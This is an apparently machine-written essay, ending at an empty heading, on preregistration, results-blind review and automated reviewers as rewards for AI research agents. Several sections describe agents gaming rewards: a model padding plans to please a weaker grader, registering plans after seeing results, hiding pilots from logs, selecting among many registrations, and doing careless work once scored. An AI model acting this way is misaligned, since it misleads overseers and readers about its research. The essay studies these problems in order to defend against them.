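The bonus also favors small studies. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) argue that when journals prefer certain results, a strategic researcher runs many small studies and reports the most persuasive ones, because a large study may be inconclusive. Suppose an agent can run either one large study, with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, or ten studies a tenth of the size, each with about an 18% chance. If the effect is real, the small studies produce at least one positive result about 86% of the time, almost as often as the large one. If there is no effect, they produce at least one 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the large study.

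An agent that considers both cases equally likely has a 63% chance of a positive result from the small studies and a 47.5% chance from the large one. A reviewer that scored the plans instead of the results would have good reason to prefer the large study because it is more precise.

### Preregistering experiments on AI systems

When an experiment runs on a computer, researchers can easily try many versions of it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines experiments in which researchers give language models the kinds of games and questions that psychologists give people. They can vary the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for discarding bad answers. Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies.

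Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates toward it, under 2,430 combinations of such choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed the expected effect and present their agreement as a sign of robustness.

To prevent this, Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding refusals or malformed answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have picked the one that gave the expected answer, which makes a later positive result less convincing. The template is meant for human researchers,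 but a research agent that runs experiments on language models makes the same choices and can try many more options.

Few AI researchers work this way. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) argues for preregistration in AI research but notes that the field's conferences and journals do not require it. Workshops on preregistration at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

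Preregistration also does not remove the reward for positive results if reviewers still score the finished paper. An agent could search for a positive result before registering, or depart from its plan, which would go unnoticed unless someone compared the plan with the paper. Findley and colleagues cite research on neurology, which has a longer history of preregistration than the social sciences. In that research, 74% of studies had no preregistration, and those that did often departed considerably from their plans.

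### Registered reports compared with ordinary papers

Registered reports contain far more null results than ordinary papers do. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a 2021 comparison in psychology by Scheel and colleagues, in which 56% of the primary outcomes in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary papers.

The 96% rate of positive results in ordinary papers is too high to be a fair record of what researchers find. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect to reach that rate. But Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that the field is notorious for low statistical power. The 44% rate in registered reports is easier to explain. For instance, it would arise if half of the hypotheses were true and studies detected 83% of real effects.

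Referees' preferences are unlikely to account for the whole difference. If 44% of completed studies had positive results, journals would have to publish positive studies about 30 times as often as null ones to reach 96%. The referees in the orthopaedic trial recommended positive manuscripts only 1.2 times as often as the others. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from authors, who may not write up null results, may search for positive ones, or may choose different hypotheses for registered reports.

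Researchers choose whether to submit a registered report, and they may do so mainly for risky hypotheses or for replications, which repeat an earlier study to check its result. Such self-selection would give registered reports more null results even if the format had no effect on anyone's behavior. Scheel acknowledged this problem when presenting preliminary figures, along with differences in how the two groups of papers were sampled.

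A higher share of null results would be no improvement if it came from worse studies. To compare the quality of registered reports and ordinary papers, Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers review 29 of the former and 57 of the latter (*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*, Center for Open Science, 2021). About half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals at around the same time. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, in random order. They rated the question and methods on eight criteria before reading the results, gave seven more ratings after reading them, and then gave four final ratings, including one for overall quality.

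On average, registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigor of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. It was slight for novelty, and *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes the two groups as no different on that criterion. This somewhat eases the worry that referees will accept dull studies if they cannot see the results. However, the Center for Open Science promotes registered reports, and its director of research was one of the study's lead authors.

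Matching papers by lead author accounts for the possibility that more careful researchers write registered reports, but the same researcher may still choose the format for the project with the strongest design. Referees of a registered report can also point out mistakes while there is still time to fix them, which may explain part of the advantage. To provide the same benefit, an automated reviewer would have to give useful advice as well as a score.

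Randomized trials could rule out self-selection. The Scientist reported that *BMC Psychology* would run the first such trial of results-free review, with referees seeing the results only at the end. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, is recruiting journals to run randomized trials of a related format, in which referees request extra work and the journal approves a plan for it before the authors carry it out. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (June 2026), a review presented at a psychology conference, still called the evidence on registered reports limited.

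A developer can avoid self-selection by applying results-blind scoring to every study an agent runs. But the figures for humans come from authors who chose to be scored this way, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for an agent that has no choice.

### Reviewers who guess the result

A reviewer who cannot see the result can still guess it. Suppose a reviewer would add 2 points for a positive result but has to score the plan before the result is known. If the reviewer thinks the result will be positive with probability *p* and averages over the possible outcomes, the plan receives a bonus of 2*p*. A safe plan with *p* = 0.9 gains 1.8 points, while a risky one with *p* = 0.2 gains 0.4. An agent can no longer raise its score by searching for positive results, but it can still do so by choosing questions that the reviewer expects to have positive answers.

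The special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* suggests that human referees do think ahead in this way. It attracted 19 submissions, nine of them plans for studies not yet carried out. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight papers without review, and they sent the other ten to referees and accepted three. For two of the three, the authors collected their data only after the review, and for the third, the data already existed but the authors had not seen the results. All three were therefore reviewed before their authors knew the findings, whereas researchers who submit results-stripped papers usually know theirs already.

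Findley and colleagues, who edited the issue, found that referees paid much more attention than usual to theory and to whether the design could answer the question. The journal's regular editors thought the reviews were better than average. Referees also seemed willing to take part, since 37% of those invited declined, compared with the journal's usual 47%. But the issue had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same papers would have fared with their results included.

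Referees noticed when authors listed many hypotheses in the hope that at least one would succeed, which the editors call hypothesis trolling. Authors can still search for a positive result this way within an approved plan. At a 5% significance threshold, ten independent tests of false hypotheses produce at least one positive result about 40% of the time. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each must meet a threshold of 0.5%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%.

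At least one pair of authors, Huff and Kruszewska, responded to the new incentive as intended. They reported their planned analysis and showed how slightly different choices would have changed its results. They told the editors that results-blind review removed the incentive to present only significant findings and leave out models sensitive to such choices.

The referees were reluctant to endorse studies that might produce null results, and kept asking whether a study would advance the debate if its hypotheses failed. They thought that many of the rejected papers, and one of the accepted ones, would not. Sometimes the theory seemed so implausible that disproving it would teach readers little. In other cases, the paper did not address a simpler explanation, or the experiment was so far removed from the theory that a null result would show only that the test was poor.

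Some of these objections are reasonable. A mismatch between theory and experiment is a flaw in the method, and it would undermine a positive result too. The complaint that disproving an implausible theory teaches little is about the value of the finding, and resembles Frankel and Kasy's case for letting results count. A reviewer that scores method and value separately could keep these objections apart.

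Findley and colleagues also explain why null results face more objections in ordinary review. Problems such as omitted variables can cast doubt on any finding, but reviewers object to small samples and noisy measurements mainly when the result is null. Authors with a positive result can even argue that they found an effect despite the noise. A results-blind referee has to decide whether the sample is large enough before knowing whether the result is positive or null.

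Authors who expect results-blind review may turn to studies in which a null result would be informative, such as a test of two theories that predict opposite effects or the next small step in an established line of research. Some of the editors welcomed more systematic testing of existing theories, while others feared that it would discourage ambitious new ones. Training an agent on results-blind scores could also steer it away from ambitious theories, since a reviewer may see the value of a small step more easily than that of a new theory that will probably fail.

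### Rewarding models for research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to write better research plans without running any experiments. They built their training data from published papers. For each paper, a model wrote a research goal describing the problem the researchers had faced and a rubric of features a good plan should have. A second model selected the best examples and cut each rubric to ten items.

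One of the goals was to improve the documentation that language models read before they use software tools. Its rubric required the proposed system to be fully automated, to try diverse uses of the tools, and to decide when to stop revising. Some of these requirements appeared in the goal, but the model had to infer the others.

The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. The grader is a copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B, frozen before training began. It sees the goal, the plan, the rubric and a reference solution based on the original paper. For each rubric item, the grader lists any violations of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. The plan satisfies an item only if the grader finds no violations. The reward is

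(satisfied rubric items ÷ all rubric items) − penalty for excessive length or wrong format

Nothing in this formula depends on a result, so the model cannot earn more by finding a positive one or making one up.

Past results may still affect the reward through the rubric. Goel and colleagues told the model that wrote the rubrics to leave out specific outcome figures that nobody could have predicted. But the model saw the whole paper, and the machine learning papers had all been accepted at NeurIPS or ICLR. If these conferences mostly accept papers whose methods worked, the rubrics will tend to describe successful methods. Plans that resemble past successes could then score higher than plans that would test whether a popular method works. Goel and colleagues did not test for this.

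Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals to test whether the training had worked. Three experts judged the plans for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original. They found the trained model's plan sounder in 72.5% of comparisons and more likely to lead to good outcomes in 73.4%, but more feasible in only 36.4%, partly because the trained model's plans had become more complicated.

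Training for too long made the reward less reliable. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude had helped select the training examples but did not set the rewards. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Its ratings of the plans' efficiency also rose, while Claude's fell. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. A model can thus learn to game a reward for plans even when there are no results to exaggerate.

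### Scores before and after the experiments

Nobody carried out the plans in that study, so the experts' predictions of better outcomes remain untested. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

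The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores predicted the later ones perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them.

| Criterion | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 |
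| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 |

The AI ideas started with higher scores than the human ones on every criterion and ended with lower scores, although the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once. Early scores correlated only weakly with later ones in both groups, but these correlations are imprecise because there were so few projects. For the overall score, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ones, so early scores may have had some predictive value.

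A low correlation does not necessarily mean the early scores were wrong. The later scores depended heavily on whether the method had worked, and for effectiveness, reviewers directly rated whether it had beaten existing methods. If those reviewers preferred positive results, good results-blind scores should differ somewhat from theirs. Si and colleagues also collected no early scores for soundness, so their study cannot be used to tell whether judgments of the method made before the results agree with those made after.

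The reviewers' comments give better reasons for concern. Early reviewers often assumed when scoring that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that everything depended on how they turned out. Assuming success amounts to setting *p* at 1, which gives every plan the full bonus for a positive result.

Early reviewers also said little about experimental design. They almost entirely overlooked the missing comparisons, unusual measures of success and high computing costs that later reviewers criticized, though a careful reader might have spotted some of these problems in the original plans. An automated reviewer that scores plans would need to look for such flaws without seeing the finished experiments.

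The study also shows how a plan can earn credit for work that nobody does. Six of the AI ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. One of the six plans included recruiting native speakers of different languages, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution, but a later reviewer listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist.

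These six ideas do not explain the overall drop, since AI ideas still lost significantly more points than human ones when Si and colleagues left them out. But they show an advantage of registered reports over rewards for plans alone, because a stage 2 referee would notice that the native speakers were missing. A model rewarded only for its plan has no reason to propose only feasible studies, unless the grader is good at judging feasibility.

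### Testing a results-blind automated reviewer

None of these studies measured the result gap of an automated reviewer that scores studies before seeing their results, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In the simplest case there would be no gap to measure, because the reviewer reads the same text however the study turns out. Measuring the gap is useful when the text might reveal the outcome, or when the reviewer can revise its score after seeing the results.

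Experimenters could adapt the procedure that Soderberg and colleagues used with human reviewers. An automated reviewer would score a study's methods, read either a positive or a null result, then score the methods again. The first scores should be the same on average for both groups, so any gap between the groups' second scores would show how much the result affects the reviewer's judgment of the methods. Developers would remove this bias by keeping only the first score.

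Experimenters would need a separate test of whether the reviewer's guesses about results affect its scores. They could ask the reviewer to estimate how likely each plan is to produce a positive result, then check whether, among equally rigorous plans, it gives higher scores to the ones it considers more likely to do so. If it does, an agent trained on its scores would learn to avoid questions that are likely to have a negative answer.

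## Keeping the plan fixed and the outcome hidden

Results-blind scoring requires that the agent commit to its plan before seeing the outcome, and that the reviewer be unable to infer the outcome from the plan. Both conditions are harder to guarantee with AI systems than with people. An agent can run a whole study in secret within minutes, and a language model reviewing the plan may be able to predict how such studies turn out.

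### Registering after the fact

An agent that experiments on software can run a study, look at the result and then register the plan, without having to recruit and pay participants as a psychologist would. Vaccaro discusses an argument by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because expense used to limit how many versions researchers tried and they now need another limit. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to declare that they have not begun collecting data. A false declaration could damage a scientist's reputation, which may not deter an agent because it may not have one.

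An agent can gain from knowing the result even if the score depends only on the plan. It can choose a hypothesis and an outcome measure to fit what it has seen, which makes the plan look unusually well judged. It also gains if anyone rewards the finding separately, for example by choosing which finished reports to keep.

The damage depends on whether the registered study uses new data. Suppose an agent tests 20 treatments that do nothing, and one of them looks effective by chance. If the agent registers that test and repeats it on the same data, the result will be positive every time. If it has to collect new data, the chance of a positive result falls to 5%. Many computer experiments involve no new data, because the agent runs the same script on the same benchmark.

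Short feasibility tests are sensible, but they could show even an honest agent part of the answer early. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), for example, the agent runs such tests on its three best ideas before choosing one. Vaccaro's template allows for pilots by letting researchers register in stages, with rules for what they will do next. For instance, they might commit to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

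An agent can also select results without breaking any rule about timing. Suppose it registers 14 studies of useless treatments, each before collecting the data, and reports only the best result. The chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With 45 studies, it is about 90%. At the price Horton and colleagues give, these would cost $45 and take less than 25 minutes. Every registration would be genuine, but a reader who saw only one would be misled. Readers would need to know about all 45 to apply the Bonferroni correction, which would require a significance level of about 0.1%.

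### Time stamps, locked data and counts

A preregistration's time stamp is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the record. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a study of AI agents' reliability, stored its preregistration in its own code repository and acknowledges that this is weaker than using an outside registry, since a repository's owners can rewrite its history.

Researchers can show that a plan has not changed by publishing its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. In *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous research agents, the software would start the main run only if 167 files matched their recorded hashes. This check did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the team recorded later from a version it had uploaded before the run.

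A hash chain extends this protection to a whole sequence of events. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches, and a checking program can find the first mismatch. Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every later hash, so an outsider needs to hold a recent one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) does this by posting hashes to a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Its designers state that the system protects the events it records but does not guarantee that it records every event. An agent could therefore run a secret pilot and leave it out of the log.

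Another remedy is to withhold the outcome data until the plan is fixed. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes a framework for agents that analyze brain scans. The agent turns a research question into a plan in a standard format, and the software hashes and locks the plan before reading any outcome data. After that, the agent cannot change the outcome measure, the correction for multiple tests or the criteria for replication. HLER, the system described in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), similarly requires the human in charge to choose the question and approve the method before seeing the final estimates.

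Locking works only if the agent has no other way to reach the data. It cannot hide a public dataset that the agent has already downloaded, or a published result that the model learned in training. Researchers may also skip the locking step. The neuroimaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) can seal a commitment before an analysis runs, but three analyses by outside collaborators had no sealed commitment. The collaborators stated their hypotheses in their own protocols, and the platform examined one of the analyses only after it was complete.

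Counting attempts deals with selection more directly. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes software that reports every run to an outside service when it ends, including runs that crash. The final record shows how many runs there were and how many the researchers kept. The record omits anything done without the software. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, open-source research assistant with a similar gap. Its software logs the agent's actions, and the agent has no tool for writing to the log, but the log does not yet cover work sent to rented cloud machines.

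A company that trains a research agent is better placed than a journal to close these gaps. It controls the machines the agent uses, so it can block unrecorded runs and count the rest, while a journal has to trust the authors' count.

A record of the plan can make later changes visible, though it does not prevent them. Fujimura preregistered five runs of the research system, not counting an earlier pilot. After seeing three results, Fujimura amended the plan to include the pilot and drop the last run. Fujimura disclosed this as a deviation, so readers can judge whether the change favored the system.

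### Preregistering for the next language model

Some studies use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to sort thousands of texts into categories. Researchers cannot lock the data in such a study, because anyone can query a released model and adjust the prompt until it gives the answer they want. This is a form of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one produces the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the analysis before the instrument exists:

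1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister all of them, with a rule for which future models will qualify.
3. Wait until a company releases the first qualifying model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. It might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It should also specify how many unusable answers disqualify a model.

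Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020. Language models were not yet widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI-written reviews to be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Someone promoting a diet might want the second day to be lower, but nobody had changed the participants' diets, and the second day was lower about half the time.

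They tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording of the prompt, the use of examples, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per prompt. These choices could change the results a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time with the basic prompt, but labeled 13% as AI-written when given them in groups of ten.

A configuration counted as a hack if it pushed the answer at least three percentage points in the desired direction. The researchers first ran the configurations on 14 existing models, then preregistered the experiment on March 25, 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and they tested it and five subsequent models. The table's last row, calculated from their published results, shows how often any configuration reached the threshold.

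| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0% AI-written | Second day lower in about 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a hack | 3% | 53% |
| Hacks found | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Hacks that failed in the preregistered test | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Share of all valid results that reached the threshold | 12% | 24% |

The protocol would have stopped nearly three-quarters of the hacks. With the food diaries, 27% of hacks worked again on the next model, hardly more than the 24% of all configurations that reached the threshold, so searching on the old model gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage on the new one. With the peer reviews, 26% of hacks worked again, about twice the rate for all configurations, so some of them exploited a weakness that the models shared.

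Some of the hacks probably failed to carry over because they were flukes that would have disappeared in any repeat. A model that guessed at random on 100 diary pairs would get at least 53% right about 31% of the time, while a conventional significance test would require 59%. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks when Thomas and colleagues imagined a more strategic cheat, who registered either the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. It stopped at least half when only one company's models qualified, although some of those comparisons rest on few cases.

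To check that the safeguard did not also hide real effects, the researchers resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. Tests on the next model confirmed these effects about as often as repeat tests on the same model did.

Committing to a single configuration in advance prevents a researcher from searching for a hack. Waiting for a newer model would not give the same protection, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still allowed at least one hack, which a researcher who was free to search could have found.

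A researcher could also weaken the protocol by making many private registrations. If each diary hack has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, a researcher who registers five has about an 80% chance that at least one will carry over. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that the OSF registry eventually makes registrations public.

The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which is short for a human project but impractical for an agent that trains on thousands of studies. The agent's developers might instead hold back a model that it has never been able to query, though Thomas and colleagues did not test this.

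### What a reviewer can infer from a plan

The description of a finished study may reveal its outcome. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) examined records of clinical trials that had posted results. In 13.7% of the comparisons between treatment groups, a group's description contained outcome-related wording, such as "responded" or "remission". The safer version of the records left out every field that exists only after a trial has ended.

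Removing such clues from a full paper is laborious. For *FrontierScience Bench*, which tests whether models can reconstruct research methods, Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues (2025) removed the methods and results from 88 papers. They checked each paper by hand twice and still warned that hints might remain. Three attempts to automate the work failed. A plan written before the experiment avoids this problem because it contains no results.

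A reviewer who cannot see the result may still predict it from the plan. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods and asked which would do better on more benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for finding related papers, chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 cases. On 45 comparisons in language research, it got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%. The difference is only seven comparisons, so its advantage over the experts is uncertain. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects, which it could not have seen in training.

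More recent models can make useful predictions without such training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system, then compared its ranking of the changes with the actual ranking. When the model had no records of earlier experiments, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 in one set of five research settings and 0.63 in another. With such records, the averages rose to 0.77 and 0.73.

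In one case, Claude had to predict how a variant of the Muon training algorithm would affect a small language model that already used Muon. A simpler statistical method predicted an improvement because similar changes had helped other models. Claude predicted that performance would worsen by 0.035 units, and it worsened by 0.036. Other models' predictions were far less accurate. When 13 models were given no past records, their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 in one setting, so how much a reviewer can infer depends heavily on which model it is.

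Results in the natural sciences appear harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. But many questions required a specific number or explanation, whereas a reviewer who prefers positive results needs to guess only whether the study will find an effect.

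A reviewer's guess about the outcome can also affect the score it gives when the guess is wrong. In the same experiment, experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered unpredictable and 80% on those they considered most predictable. Models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they considered the outcome. An automated reviewer could therefore score a plan higher because it is confident the plan will succeed, even when that confidence has no basis.

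Fujimura's experiment suggests that research agents often choose questions with somewhat predictable answers. Two AI reviewers read each of five agent-written papers twice, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they called the main answer "partly" predictable from the design. The agent had chosen its questions partly because their answers were hard to predict. But the reviewers had read the results, and an outcome often seems more predictable in hindsight. To measure how much a results-blind reviewer can infer, experimenters would have to ask it to predict the outcome before showing it the results.

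### The reward for an expected result

Suppose a results-blind reviewer has a positive-result preference worth 2 points and scores plans by this rule:

score = quality + 2 × predicted chance of success

A safe question with a 0.9 chance of success gets a bonus of 1.8 points, while an open question with a 0.3 chance gets 0.6. If the plans are equally good, the safe question scores 1.2 points higher.

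If the predictions were accurate, a reviewer that saw the results and added 2 points for each positive one would give the safe question the same average advantage. Blinding prevents a reviewer from rewarding a lucky result, but it doesn't prevent the reviewer from rewarding a positive result it expects.

Questions with expected answers usually teach less. Information theory measures the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, in bits, as

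−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a yes. An even chance gives 1 bit, the maximum. The safe question carries 0.47 bits and the open one 0.88, so the reviewer favors the question whose answer would resolve about half as much uncertainty.

Developers could try to correct for this by having another model estimate each plan's chance of success and then subtracting the bonus. But good design also raises the chance of success. A larger sample, for example, makes a real effect easier to detect, so a crude correction would penalize careful plans along with safe ones.

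Scientists also seem to prefer ideas they consider probable. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists who had recently published papers to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own work. Participants rated how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it. In a statistical model of willingness to adopt, probability had a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel.

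These ratings do not show that the scientists would score a risky plan unfairly, because someone deciding how to spend the next year has good reason to prefer an idea that will probably work. But a reviewer trained on such choices would learn to prefer ideas that are likely to succeed or familiar. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings, but with separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, so a developer using it could decide how much weight to give each.

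The AI systems that proposed the hypotheses had a related bias. All 26 predicted no effect less often than human authors did. An agent built on such a model may rarely propose a study expected to find no effect, and a reviewer that rewards expected success would further discourage such proposals.

Some researchers want to reward predicted success deliberately. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to train models that generate ideas, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for research agents. The argument is that experiments are expensive, so an agent should run the most promising ones first. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI experiments, better predictions helped when a model could run only 3 of 16 candidates. Rewarding predicted success makes sense when the goal is to improve a product on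 a fixed budget, but when the goal is to find out which claims are true, it will discourage tests of ideas that the reviewer wrongly expects to fail.

### Careless work after the score is fixed

An agent whose score is final before the experiment begins has no reason to do the experiment well. Suppose a plan earns 6 points and careful work takes away the equivalent of 1 point, perhaps because the developers penalize computing time. Without a later check, the agent ends up 1 point better off if it is careless.

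The second stage of a registered report can remove this incentive. Suppose the agent loses all 6 points if a reviewer finds that it did not follow its plan properly. Let *q* be the chance that the check catches careless work and *f* the chance that it wrongly fails careful work. Being careful then pays if

6(*q* − *f*) > 1

If the check never fails careful work, it needs to catch only about 17% of careless work. If it wrongly fails 10% of careful work, it needs to catch about 27% of careless work.

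In Fujimura's system, a reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 checked each draft against the agent's time-stamped plans and records. In a study of whether satellite data could help map small wetlands, it found that the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. Another study asked whether similar data could help match wetlands with similar water levels through the year. The agent had planned a control using scrambled data, which changed the results as much as the real data did. It had written a rule for qualifying its claims in such a case, but the reviewer found that it did not apply the rule in the abstract.

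The agent added the missing conditions to the first paper and withdrew the main claim of the second, stating that the benefit was not established. Across all five papers, it fully accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms and partly accepted the rest. Nobody reviewed the final versions again. The agent was also not being trained on a score, so the experiment does not show how an agent would respond if it stood to lose points.

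The second stage could reintroduce a scoring gap between null and positive studies, even though the original score was blind, because the reviewer now sees the results. The referees in the orthopaedic trial found about twice as many errors in the manuscript that reported no difference between treatments as in the positive version. If an automated reviewer wrongly failed 10% of careful null studies but only 5% of careful positive ones, the null studies would average 5.4 and the positive ones 5.7.

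Developers can reduce this risk by automating parts of the check. In *CONFIRM*, ordinary code computes every number after the plan is locked, and fixed tests determine whether the agent may report a claim as supported. A reviewer can also compare the lists of planned and reported analyses without seeing the estimates. This would have exposed the missing conditions in the wetland-mapping paper, but it would not have been enough for the matching study, where the reviewer had to see the results to know that the agent's own rule applied.

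## Critics instructed to find flaws

Fujimura's reviewer acted as a critic, looking for errors by comparing an agent's drafts with the agent's plans and records. Developers can also instruct the model that scores a paper to look for flaws, hoping that a positive result will then have less influence on the score. Such instructions usually lower scores, but it is much less certain that they make scores more accurate or fairer to null results.

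### Four kinds of critic

The simplest critic is an ordinary reviewer instructed to be strict. It still weighs strengths against weaknesses and gives an overall score. The AI Scientist's reviewer is a critic of this kind when it is prompted to reject papers it is uncertain about.

Other critics look only for errors. They return a list of findings, often with a severity grade for each, and do not judge the paper as a whole. Developers then have to decide how the findings affect the score.

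Developers can also train a critic on work with known flaws. An early example is CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and trained on programs in which people had planted bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports that trained critics caught more bugs in model-written code than people did on their own, but also flagged some that did not exist.

Finally, developers can pair a critic with a defender (a model or person) that answers each criticism, and count only the criticisms that survive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source reviewing service that uses a similar method, in which authors can challenge a criticism and the model then defends it or concedes. This doesn't help if the defender concedes too easily. The agent in Fujimura's experiment accepted all 40 of its reviewer's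 criticisms at least in part, so as a defender it would have filtered out none of them.

### Why lower scores are not better discrimination

A critic's recall is the share of flawed studies it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound studies it flags. Both rise when a critic objects more readily. A critic that flags every study has a recall of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%, so its flags don't help distinguish flawed studies from sound ones.

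Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made under uncertainty, separates the readiness to object from the ability to tell flawed work from sound work. Suppose a critic assigns each study a level of suspicion and flags every study above some threshold. The levels follow a bell curve for sound studies and an equally wide curve, shifted upward, for flawed ones. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

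*d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-positive rate)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A critic with a *d′* of 0 does no better than chance.

A critic with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 16% has a *d′* of 1. If a stricter prompt raises these rates to 84% and 50%, *d′* is still 1, so the prompt has changed the critic's threshold for calling a study flawed but not its ability to tell flawed studies from sound ones. The critic now catches more flawed studies, but it also flags half of the sound ones.

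Telling The AI Scientist's reviewer to reject papers when uncertain raised the share of conference-rejected papers it also rejected (recall) from 55% to 82%. It also raised the share of conference-accepted papers it rejected (the false-positive rate) from 15% to 41%. The reviewer's ability to distinguish the two groups, measured by *d′*, barely changed, going from 1.16 to 1.14.

Subtracting the same number of points from every paper achieves even less, because it changes neither their ranking nor the incentives of an agent that learns from differences between scores.

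### One added instruction in a code audit

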